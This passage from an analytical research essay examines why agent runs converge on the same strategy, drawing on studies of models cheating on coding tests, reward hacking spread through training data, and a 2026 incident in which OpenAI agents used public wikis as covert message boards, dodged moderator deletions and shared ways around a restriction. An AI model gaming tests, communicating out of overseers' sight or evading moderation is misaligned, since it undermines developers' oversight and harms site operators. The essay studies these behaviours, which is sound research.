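| Several submissions instead of one | Average of all models | 349 software repairs | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests also brought cheating close to zero, though it made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only was especially effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by altering them. It could still have cheated in other ways, so many of its runs evidently did not switch to another method when their usual one failed.

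Under stricter instructions, with the same tests and tools, GPT-5 went from cheating on nearly every short problem to cheating on about one in a hundred. The available actions therefore can't explain the choice unless we also consider what the agent is trying to do. Simon made the same qualification about people, whose behaviour reflects their environment in light of their goals.

Instructions don't always have this much influence. Rogero reprints results from a METR experiment in which a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and also in 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 70% when it asked the model not to "reward hack" (exploit a flawed score). The rates are all multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 runs. If so, even the gap between 70% and 95% could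 be due to chance.

### Do different models make the same choice?

If the environment determines the strategy, different models should choose the same one when they face the same task. The leading models in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* all gathered information before moving, which makes sense in a game that hides most of the map, but they differed in how long they took to finish. On the largest grid, GPT-5 mini averaged 42 steps in the games it won and GPT-5.2 averaged 85, with similar success rates (30% and 26% of 50 games). The environment seems to explain the broad strategy but not how each model carried it out.

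Models given the same tasks behaved very differently in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026). Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small programming tasks based on the ImpossibleBench design, each with one test that contradicted the description. Seven models attempted every task under six conditions, for 120 runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs, always by changing its solution rather than editing the test. The other four models cheated in 65% to 86% of runs.

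The task left the models a choice, although someone who had tested only Gemini might have concluded otherwise. In 238 of 240 runs, Claude followed the description, left the contradictory test failing and reported the problem. But the original instructions were in conflict, because they asked for a solution that followed the description and also made acceptance depend on passing every test. Each model apparently had its own way of resolving that conflict. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction to put the description ahead of the tests and report any conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs.

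A model that rarely cheats on one set of tasks can cheat often on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated on these tasks, but it cheated on 43% of Ghosh's problems that had one wrong test.

Models can also agree on whether to cheat and disagree about how. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 had similar cheating rates of 54%, 50% and 49%. Zhong and colleagues had a language model sort the successful attempts into four methods. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder altered the tests in more than 79% of their attempts, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Two attempts by one of the Claude models would therefore match at least 62% of the time, compared with at most 40% for GPT-5. (GPT-5's runs could be more alike than this on any single task, since these figures pool many tasks.)

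When only one expected result was wrong, the OpenAI models mostly wrote an exception for the tested case, but the Claude and Qwen models still mostly changed the tests. The kind of contradiction therefore affected the method mainly in the OpenAI models.

Disagreement of this kind is strong evidence that the task alone does not determine the choice, but agreement could also come from similar training.

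### When several options work equally well

If the environment is the whole explanation, adding equally good options should make runs more varied. The effective number of strategies should be close to 4 in a task with four strategies that work equally well and take equal effort, and close to 8 in a task with eight.

The environment can't explain why runs agree on some simple tasks, because it gives little or no reward for one choice over another. Llama-Instruct usually answered 7 when West and Potts asked for a random number, and the models' prices in Feng and colleagues' auctions hardly varied from run to run. The agreement in these cases has to come from the model or its prompt.

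ImpossibleBench comes closest to testing this with agents. The option to ask for a human drew most of GPT-5's and o3's runs away from cheating, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. However, the instructions recommended asking for a human, so it was not just an equally good alternative.

For longer tasks, it is hard to know whether two strategies are equally good. One may depend on software already installed, while the other needs a download that often fails. Researchers can check by assigning runs to each strategy and comparing the results and the resources used. Lim and colleagues' experiment with forced switches was close to this test, and showed that an agent's own choice was not always the best one available, so the environment alone does not explain the choice.

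### Persistence comes from training

Eliminating failed strategies makes runs converge only if agents try something different after a failure. Lim and colleagues' agents rarely did so in ten hours of work, so if their first choices had varied, most of that variety would have remained.

Other agents switch to a new approach more readily. Rogero describes several cases from 2026 in which agents looked for another route to a test's answers after developers blocked the first. The cases involve different models and tests, and they were noticed because the agents kept trying, so they can't show how often agents give up.

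Training can change how many runs reach a shortcut even if the environment stays the same. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after more training, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model took unintended shortcuts more often in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in programming settings and 43% in the others. This is partly because the trained models were more capable and could get further in the complicated settings. Greater persistence could also lead more runs to a shortcut. In the example with ten options, raising the chance of another attempt from 50% to 90% more than triples the share of runs that reach the working option, with no change to the task.

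Evidence is mixed on whether agents turn to shortcuts because other approaches have failed. Allowing several submissions raised cheating in ImpossibleBench by only five percentage points, although agents could also run the tests themselves before submitting. In an exploratory analysis of the three models that cheated in their main experiment, Ozer and Nti found a larger effect from prompts about repeated failure and criticism, which raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%. But in another exploratory analysis, Ghosh examined 55 successful cheats by three Claude models and found that in 16 of them, the agent read the tests and went straight to the shortcut, before it had run any tests or any other approach had failed.

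## Could a chance discovery that spreads explain it?

Suppose each run of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a certain strategy, and a company starts 3,000 runs. On average, three of them will find it, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^3000

or about 95%. A strategy that hardly any run would choose is therefore likely to turn up somewhere in a large group, and its appearance is no sign of mode collapse.

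People also tend to notice such a strategy only after it has appeared. If 200 unusual strategies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a run, then 3,000 runs will produce about 60 appearances. Any particular strategy had only a 26% chance of turning up, so its appearance will look remarkable to someone who forgets the other 199.

A strategy's popularity is harder to explain by chance. If 600 of the 3,000 runs end up using the strategy that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding, independent discovery would account for only about three of them. Ten or more independent discoveries would occur in only about one in 900 groups of 3,000 runs. Either the chance of finding the strategy was much higher than it seemed, or runs copied it from one another, or training had already made the model favor it.

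### Simultaneous discovery in science

Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls these cases "multiples" and says there have been thousands in the history of science. He takes them to suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people work on the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger claim from 1961, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining.

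But luck could also produce multiples. If many people each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Here μ is the average number of discoverers and k is the actual number. If μ is 1, there is a 37% chance of no discoverers, 37% of one, 18% of two, and 6% of three.

Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, describes two tests of this idea. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in two well-known collections of multiples, including Merton's. The fit also implied that many possible discoveries never happen, so progress is less inevitable than Merton's argument suggests. A year later, he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance with two other theories, that ideas are "in the air" and that discoveries depend on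 genius. Chance had the most support, followed by ideas in the air.

Chance alone therefore fits the frequencies well, but circumstances still matter because they determine μ, which is higher when a problem is easier or more people work on it. Simonton eventually combined the three theories into a single probabilistic account.

Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous multiples also don't show how common multiples are. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, Clancy estimates that this happens to about 2.5% of projects. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found a similar rate, 2.9%, but disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents. If an abandoned idea had a constant 2% to 3% chance of being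 rediscovered each year, there would be a better than even chance that nobody rediscovered it within 20 years.

Agent runs should rediscover things far more often than scientists do. Scientists choose among countless problems and usually drop one when somebody else publishes the answer. A company may give 3,000 runs the same problem, and isolated runs never learn that another has solved it. Merton says that scientists who are far apart respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". Runs of one model have far more in common, since they have identical weights and the same task.

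Merton also warns that historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others tried and failed. This is less of a problem with agents, because developers can count the failures in the logs. If 60% of isolated runs find a strategy, finding it is not rare, and we still have to ask whether mode collapse, the training data or the environment made it so likely.

One exception is a strategy that an agent is unlikely to find at any given step but will probably find in a long run. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a shortcut at each step, and always uses it afterwards, 63% of runs will have it after 1,000 steps and 95% after 3,000. Most runs can therefore end up with the same shortcut even if the model has no strong preference for it, as long as it keeps using what works. But the agent also has to keep looking for new strategies, and the agents that Lim and colleagues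 studied rarely considered any after their first.

### Copying makes winners hard to predict

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed how copying can turn small accidents into large differences in popularity. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their world had downloaded each song.

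In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than among people who chose independently. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

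The experiment had two versions. In the first, the songs were arranged randomly. In the second, visitors who could see the download counts also saw the most downloaded songs at the top. Popularity was more unequal and less predictable in the second version. Somebody who saw only one of these worlds might conclude that its hit song was far better than the others, even though a different song had become popular in another world with similar listeners.

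Copying has a less obvious limit when the strategy is rare. Suppose each new run has a 90% chance of copying a randomly chosen earlier run and otherwise chooses for itself, with the usual 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the strategy. If the strategy's share so far is x, the next run uses it with probability

0.9x + 0.1 × 0.001

Random copying makes each group more uniform, but it doesn't make the rare strategy more common across many groups. When x averages 0.001, the strategy's average share after copying is also 0.001. The strategy takes over a few groups in which a run happened to find it early and stays absent from most of the rest.

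A rare find reliably becomes popular only if runs are more likely to copy it than to copy other strategies, perhaps because it works better or because a shared page displays it prominently. Suppose the 3,000 runs happen one after another, and half of the runs after the first find adopt it. On average, about 1,025 runs will then use it, compared with three if runs could not communicate.

Copying also lets later runs build on earlier ones. If a strategy requires two separate discoveries, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per run, a single run has a 1 in a million chance of making both, and 3,000 isolated runs have a 0.3% chance of at least one success. If every run starts with whatever earlier runs found, the group needs about 1,000 runs for the first discovery and another 1,000 for the second, and the chance of making both within 3,000 runs is about 80%. Agents can therefore come to share an elaborate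 strategy that each had almost no chance of working out alone.

### Groups of language models

Songs differ in quality, as do most strategies. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) removed that difference by having language models agree on an arbitrary letter. In the main experiment, the software repeatedly picked two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent chose from the same ten letters, shown in a random order. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five rounds, including its partners' choices, but the instructions did not mention a larger group.

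With all four models, groups of agents settled on a single letter, even though nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. With three of the models, this happened by the time the average agent had played about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus.

Some letters won much more often than others over repeated games, whereas luck alone would have made each letter win about equally often. The favourites also differed between models. The agents' individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and the groups always settled on A.

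In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, all four models chose each letter about equally often at first, but groups still tended towards one of them. Ashery and colleagues traced this in Llama 3.1, whose agents chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first rounds. Agents that matched in the first round almost always kept their letter, and those that did not match almost always switched, so the second round was also close to even.

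Agents began to prefer M in the third round. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, agents went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, 56% of third-round choices were M, and each further match made M more likely to survive.

These results complicate the claim that the group had a bias its members lacked. The agents did have a bias, but it showed only in how they responded to certain histories. They may also have had a slight initial preference, since 10,000 choices are too few to distinguish 50.8% from an even split. Either way, testing one fresh run at a time would have missed most of the effect. Separate groups of the same model can therefore reach the same answer as their members copy one another, even when isolated runs choose evenly.

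Ashery and colleagues then tested how many agents had to always play the other letter to overturn an established one. The share needed depended heavily on the model and the letter. One group of Llama 3 agents gave up its weaker letter when only 2% of its members, a single agent in a group of 48, always played the other. For one group of Llama 2 agents, the share needed was 67%.

Ordinary agents usually gain nothing by matching each other, so a lone agent would probably have less influence on them. But a message that contains a working solution gives them a different reason to copy.

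### A chance find can become a habit during training

Training can spread a discovery even if no run ever sees another run's work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the software adjusts its weights after each batch:

1. One attempt happens to use an unusual strategy.
2. The attempt succeeds and earns a higher reward than most others in its batch.
3. The software adjusts the weights to make the choices in that attempt more probable.
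4. The next batch comes from the adjusted model, so the strategy is slightly more likely to appear and earn a reward again.
5. After many repetitions, developers fix the weights and release the model, and every run starts with the same preference.

Suppose the strategy begins in 1 in 1,000 attempts and each update raises its odds by 20%. It reaches half of all attempts after about 38 updates, 90% after 50 and 99% after 63. Two runs of the finished model will then almost always match. The runs are independent, but both use weights that one lucky attempt changed during training.

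Willison (2026) suggests in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that training may have taught later agents which website to use. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

A chance discovery and mode collapse can both be part of the explanation. Chance determines which strategy training rewards, and training then removes much of the variety in the model's other strategies. The result counts as mode collapse only if there were other good strategies that the developers wanted to keep.

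Chance matters even when two strategies are equally good and equally common. If a batch contains four successes, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four use the same strategy. When that happens, the update favours only that strategy, which makes it more likely to appear in the next batch.

A rare strategy might never get its first reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this with a training method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model tries a successful strategy once in 1,000 attempts, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. About 45% of training runs with 100 groups would never include one, while almost all runs with 1,000 groups would include at least one.

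The experiments showed a threshold of this kind. Whether a model learned to switch to a new action after failing depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with that action. Near the threshold, whether it learned to switch depended on chance. The experiments used an artificial setting because OLMo 3, the real model the researchers also examined, could not yet play whole games reliably enough to train.

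### Training the same model more than once

If luck during training decides a model's strategy, repeating the training should sometimes produce a different one. The clearest example is the number experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which most training runs settled on 1 but some on 2.

Results for more complicated behaviour are harder to interpret. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models several times on games in which players could cooperate or exploit each other. In one game, two repeats ended with the average reward of always defecting, while the others did better. Those two may have broken down rather than learned to defect. They developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to write the answers and those used to train on them, their language deteriorated, and they often failed to follow the required format.

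*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with each of two rewards and measured one behavioural effect. With the first reward, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With the second, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Two people who each trained once with the first reward could therefore have reached opposite conclusions. Three runs per reward are too few to show how often each result would occur.

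Randomness late in training can also make models differ, at least in how they report their work. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) continued the training of ten partly trained versions of a model, several times each, to see how much the results differed in admitting failures. The earlier training had used a constraint that the researchers call anchoring. Keeping it for the rest of training, rather than dropping it, cut the spread among models from the same starting version by more than half. The average rate of admission did not clearly change, but the share of problems the models solved was about four percentage points lower.

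In other experiments, the starting model limited the effect of chance. Zhao and Pehlevan (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data and then used reinforcement learning to improve their mathematics. The models consistently settled on one dominant kind of output already present in the pretraining data. Models of different sizes settled on different kinds, even with the same data. Because size had a consistent influence, chance alone did not determine which kind became dominant.

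Reinforcement learning can leave a model with one strategy or several. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a model that knew several strategies ended up using only the most accurate one. But in the paper's own experiments, a model learned to use different strategies for different types of problem.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced how a rare strategy in one model became a habit in another. In their task, a model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, but it can cheat by editing either the file that contains the problem or the file that checks the solution. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers collected about 16,000 of its attempts and, as developers often do, kept only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples, or fewer than 200, were successful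 cheats.

Without first learning from these examples, only two of eight models began to cheat during reinforcement learning. Several of the others did so after imitating o4-mini. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, almost never cheated at first, but it began to within 100 training steps and eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples but hardly ever cheated. A rare behaviour in the training data could therefore become dominant, but only in some models.

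In a separate experiment, Khalifa and colleagues held the number of training examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. All three models tested began cheating sooner when more of the examples were cheats. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three proportions, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest proportion and around 50% with the larger ones.

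Each model that cheated successfully also tended to use the same method. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the check to pass everything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number to one it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that imitation followed by reinforcement learning caused a form of mode collapse in the larger model. Their evidence is that the larger model's cheating rate fell from 96% at temperature 0 to 85% at temperature 1, while the smaller model's rate stayed near 60%. This evidence is weak because both models used a single method in almost every cheat at either temperature. The models also differed in size and in whether they had imitated o4-mini, so comparing them cannot show why they chose different methods. Training several copies of the same model on the same examples would show how much the choice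 of method depended on chance.

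## How can the explanations be told apart in a real case?

Any of the five explanations could lead nine runs in ten to choose the same strategy, so counting runs isn't enough to tell the explanations apart. Researchers also have to change something, such as the model, the options or the contact between runs, and check whether most runs still choose the same strategy. The table gives each explanation's predictions for a strategy that most runs of a finished agent choose. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from an earlier point in training.

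| Explanation | Base model or earlier checkpoint | Another developer's model | Options added or removed | Runs isolated from one another | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Uses a wider mix of strategies | May have a different favourite | Runs mostly ignore added options, even good ones | Agreement remains | Runs agree from the start |
| Common in the training data | Already favours the strategy | Usually favours it too | Runs take up familiar options and ignore unfamiliar ones | Agreement remains | Runs agree from the start |
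| Few workable options | Ends with the same strategy, if it can do the task | Ends with the same strategy | Runs spread across added options that work as well | Agreement remains | Runs often fail with other options first |
| Copying | Seldom finds the strategy alone, like the finished model | Seldom finds it alone | Runs follow whichever option an early run shared | Agreement disappears | Use spreads after one run shares the strategy |
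| Chance find reinforced in training | Seldom uses the strategy before the first rewards | Seldom uses it | Runs mostly ignore added options | Agreement remains | Use rises from one checkpoint to the next |

All of these tests can mislead. A base model may never use a strategy because it can't get far enough into the task, so a low rate doesn't prove that later training created the preference. Adding an option tests whether the environment explains the choice only if the agent knows about the option and it works as well as the old one. A sudden rise in a strategy's use may only mean that somebody started more runs that day.

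Logs are more useful than dates because they can show what each run had read before it chose a strategy. If half the runs chose the strategy before reading any other run's work, copying during the task can't explain those choices.

### Ten groups instead of one

The biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück faced a similar problem in 1943. When they exposed bacteria to a virus, most died, but a few survived and had resistant descendants. Contact with the virus may have given every bacterium the same small chance of becoming resistant, or a few bacteria may have mutated by chance beforehand and passed on their resistance as they multiplied.

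Luria and Delbrück could not settle this with a single culture, so they grew many, each from a small number of bacteria, and exposed them all to the virus. If contact with the virus caused the resistance, the number of survivors should differ only modestly between cultures, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) close to the mean. If earlier mutations caused it, the numbers should differ enormously, because an early mutation leaves far more resistant descendants than a late one. The variance was many times the mean. Repeated samples from one culture varied only about as much as expected by chance, so the counting method did not explain the large variance between cultures.

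Researchers can do the same with agents. They start ten groups of 100 runs, let each run see the work of others in its own group, and block all contact between groups. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 runs choose a certain option. Here are three ways those 100 runs could fall into the groups:

| Runs that chose the option, by group | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 14, 10, 7, 13, 9, 11, 7, 14, 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
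| 0, 45, 2, 0, 31, 0, 1, 20, 0, 1 | 10 | 266 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1,000 |

The pooled rate is 10% in all three cases. If each run chooses the option independently with a probability of 0.1, the expected variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9. With ten groups, the measured variance will fall between about 3 and 19 in 95% of experiments, so the first row is consistent with independent choices. In the last row, one group is 90 above the mean and nine are 10 below it. The squared distances add up to 9,000, and dividing by nine (one less than the number of groups) gives a variance of 1,000, which independent choices would almost never produce.

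Even a little copying has a visible effect. If ρ is the correlation between the choices of two runs in the same group, the expected variance is

variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here N is the number of runs in a group and p is the average chance of choosing the option. Suppose two runs in a group have a 10% chance of making the same choice because of copying, and otherwise choose independently. Then ρ is 0.1, and the expected variance rises from 9 to about 98.

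This comparison works only if the groups run under the same conditions. If one group's search tool returned different web pages from the others', its runs might choose different strategies even without copying. Researchers should therefore assign runs to groups at random and start all the groups at the same time.

A low variance doesn't rule out copying either. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, agents copied one another heavily, yet their groups always settled on A when they could choose any letter, so the variance across ten such groups would be zero. Some runs should therefore work entirely alone, for comparison. If 60% of solitary runs choose an option and nearly all grouped runs do, contact accounts for the difference.

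### When the luck came before the runs

The isolation test can't distinguish a chance find that training reinforced from a strategy the model learned from pretraining text. If one attempt during training stumbled on a strategy, and later rewards raised its probability to 90%, ten isolated groups of the finished model would each contain about 90 runs that use it, and the variance would again be near 9. All the groups would inherit the result of one accident, much as all of Luria and Delbrück's cultures would have been resistant if they had come from a single resistant bacterium. A strategy learned from pretraining text and used at the same rate would produce the same counts and variance.

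Testing earlier checkpoints can distinguish these explanations. If solitary runs of the base model already choose the strategy 80% of the time, the preference came from pretraining. If they choose it 30% of the time, alongside several good alternatives that later disappear, that suggests mode collapse. If the rate stays around 0.1% until partway through reinforcement learning and then climbs, training has probably reinforced a strategy that the model rarely found at first. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of runs.

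A strategy's rate could also climb because the strategy is so much better than the alternatives that training would always have found it, rather than because of luck. Developers could check by repeating the training several times from the checkpoint just before the climb and seeing whether the strategy's rate climbs each time.

### Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki

Between May and July 2026, AI agents left about 18,000 posts on public websites that they were only meant to read. Investigators Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the finding on September 4. About 17,000 of the posts were on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that people had almost stopped using. The agents described themselves as OpenAI's, and the investigators found that the network traffic supported this. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for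 more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards.

The agents had to look up facts on the web and answer a series of questions, most of them within a short time limit. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a posted answer could save a later agent a search. The investigators could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

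The runs may not have converged. The posts contain more than 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves, but the public record doesn't include the number of runs that attempted these tasks. If each name belonged to a different run, about three quarters of the runs left messages if there were 5,000 in total, but fewer than 1% did if there were 500,000. In the second case, leaving messages would be a rare behaviour that appeared because the deployment was so large.

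Concentration among the posts is easier to establish but less useful. Two posts drawn at random would be from the same site about 89% of the time. This differs from the collision probability for runs, because there were about five posts per name, and an agent that returned to a page many times is counted each time.

The agents left messages for one another, often used old wikis to do it, and put most of the messages on DSEWiki. These choices may have different explanations.

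### What the dates favour

The table combines the timelines from Willison and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin to post lists of links on DSEWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices and removes posts |
| June 16 | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
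| June 19 | Agents respond to further deletions by making backup copies |
| June 21 | Visits from OpenAI's network addresses begin |
| June 22 | The agents stop posting |
| July 1–2 | Agents return briefly to post on a different topic |

The agents tested another wiki almost two weeks before they first posted on DSEWiki. If the model had strongly favoured DSEWiki from the start, the agents should have tried it among their first sites. The delay fits better with a search through possible sites or a chance find. This evidence is weak, because the agents of May 11 and May 24 may have come from different models or checkpoints, and some failed attempts may have left no trace.

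The June surge is evidence for copying, because each message gives later agents something to find and a reason to return, so use should start slowly and then accelerate. But OpenAI may have started many more runs on June 16 or switched to a newer checkpoint. We can't rule out either possibility from the dates alone, without the number of runs per day.

The messages are better evidence. From June 16, the agents asked each other for answers and pooled their results. One agent posted advice on getting around a restriction, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. These runs clearly influenced one another, so their agreement can't be used to estimate how often a solitary run would have chosen the same site.

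Copying explains what agents did after they reached the board, but not how each new agent got there. A run starts with no memory of other runs, and a nearly abandoned wiki is not an obvious place to meet. Agents researching the same obscure statistic might have found their predecessors' pages through a search or a link on another site, or the address might already have been in their weights. A record of the pages each agent opened before its first visit would help distinguish these routes, but the investigators could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki.

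### Why use old wikis?

The investigators found the board partly by asking another developer's model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, where to look. In their account, which Willison quotes, they asked it to list kinds of website software that agents in this position might be able to write to, and the list included early wikis. When they asked for leading examples, UseModWiki was the second wiki program Kimi named. The affected wikis appear to run UseModWiki or versions of it.

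Kimi's answer counts against the idea that the choice of software came from something peculiar to OpenAI's training. It fits two other explanations about equally well. Kimi and the OpenAI agents may have learned about UseModWiki from the same public text, or few well-known programs may meet the requirements. The investigators can't use this query to tell them apart because their question included the main requirement.

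The investigators asked Kimi before they found the posts, which makes the match more impressive than an explanation fitted afterwards. But Kimi suggested several categories of software and the investigators probed each of them, so one match is less surprising than it would be if Kimi had made only one guess. Kimi also named a program that many sites can use, not DSEWiki itself, so its answer does little to explain why most of the messages ended up there.

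Mowshowitz reports that researchers also asked Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for message boards if it went rogue, and used the answers in their search. A fairer comparison would put the same question to models from several developers, a hundred times each in separate conversations, and count how often the answers named the affected software or sites. The models would need to predate September 2026, because later ones may have been trained on news reports about the case.

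### More than twenty possible sites

The agents had many alternatives to DSEWiki. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and that Von Arx said her group had credible finds on 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above 10. The sites include a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts high school teacher in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by two universities.

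If these finds are correct, a shortage of workable sites can't explain why most of the messages were on DSEWiki. Byrd also told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that the agents "tried a variety of venues". That is some evidence against an extreme form of mode collapse, in which the model could only ever choose one site. It doesn't rule out a milder form, since nobody has compared how widely the choice of site varies across solitary runs with how widely it varies for the base model.

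The environment better explains why many of the sites were old or obscure. Agents could only use places where posting was possible, and messages last longer where few people are watching. They had apparently tried famous wikis too. Cybernews' *Wikimedia uncovers unauthorized activity by OpenAI’s AI agents across its platforms* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found test edits on several of its wikis by agents it attributes to OpenAI. The edits were in practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. By contrast, a board on DSEWiki lasted for weeks, even though a moderator began removing posts on June 2.

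The twenty sites can't be counted as independent discoveries. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, told Reuters that he provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, including DSEWiki. An agent that knew about one of these wikis might easily have found the others. The agents may also have sent each other from site to site, since the early posts on DSEWiki were lists of links.

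The way investigators searched may make the sites look more connected than they were. Many looked for text, usernames or questions that had already appeared on the German wiki. For example, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for similar names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This method easily finds sites used by the same group, but it could miss a separate group of agents with different names and questions. Finding such a group would be especially useful because it would show where agents went without contact with the German wiki.

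Most of the newly found sites hold only a handful of posts, and volunteers have not traced most of them to any company. Nolan reports close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July, compared with thousands on DSEWiki. Copying would produce roughly this pattern, with many boards that start small and one that grows much larger than the rest. But sites differ in which edits they save. DSEWiki keeps all edits of more than 64 characters, while the threshold on another site is 100. DSEWiki may therefore have a larger share of the surviving posts than of all the posts that agents made.

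### Did training teach agents the address?

Willison suggests that training taught later agents which site to use, which would explain how runs with no memory kept ending up at the same obscure wiki. If answers found there earned higher rewards, training would have reinforced visits to the wiki. Posting answers for other agents would bring no direct reward, but training could reinforce that too if the agents that posted answers also used ones they found there.

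Willison's explanation works only if OpenAI was training the model on these tasks. If the tasks were a test, success on the wiki would not have affected later agents, because developers normally leave the weights unchanged during a test. The investigators are unsure what the tasks were for, and this is a serious gap in the case for his explanation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something similar on a message board inside the company's own systems. It reports rare cases in which agents communicated without permission during training. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of other training, in which agents were allowed to work together. Often one agent left a note for its own later use, and others noticed it and realised they could use the same place to collaborate. Severe cases became more common during one training run. In July 2026, agents communicating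 through such a board converged on a multi-day attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack.

OpenAI's account makes it more plausible that training encouraged agents to leave messages for one another. It doesn't mention the wiki, so it isn't evidence that training taught them a particular address. The rate may also have risen because notes piled up during the training run, giving later agents more to find. Testing each checkpoint with an empty board would separate changes in the model from the effect of accumulated notes.

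The agents' brief return to DSEWiki on July 1, after more than a week without posts, fits Willison's suggestion. But some of the old pages may still have been online, in which case the new agents could have found them just as earlier ones had.

### A label that appeared twice

Mowshowitz points to a naming habit that appeared both on the wiki and on OpenAI's internal board. On June 19, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting wiki pages in alphabetical order. They began giving backup copies names starting with "ZZZ" so the moderator would reach them last. In July, a message on the internal board included a mailbox label containing "zz". Mowshowitz argues that the label came from the wiki.

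The letters had a practical purpose on the wiki. If they had none on the internal board, their reappearance there would suggest that one group of agents had picked up the habit from the other, possibly through training or because some agents had read both boards.

OpenAI's repairs in early July also cleared the internal board, so agents that arrived later could not have copied the label from its old messages. They could still have read it on a public site, learned it in training or come up with it themselves. People often put "zz" at the start of a file name to move it to the bottom of a list, so the model had probably seen the habit in its pretraining data. A two-letter match among thousands of messages is also not very surprising.

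Solitary runs of a checkpoint from before June 19 would help distinguish chance from training. If "zz" already appeared in 5% of the names made up in those runs, the label could easily have appeared on both boards by chance. If it never appeared in 3,000 runs but was common at later checkpoints, training would be the better explanation. Neither result would explain why the agents chose DSEWiki, since both concern only how they name things.

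### The evidence that is missing

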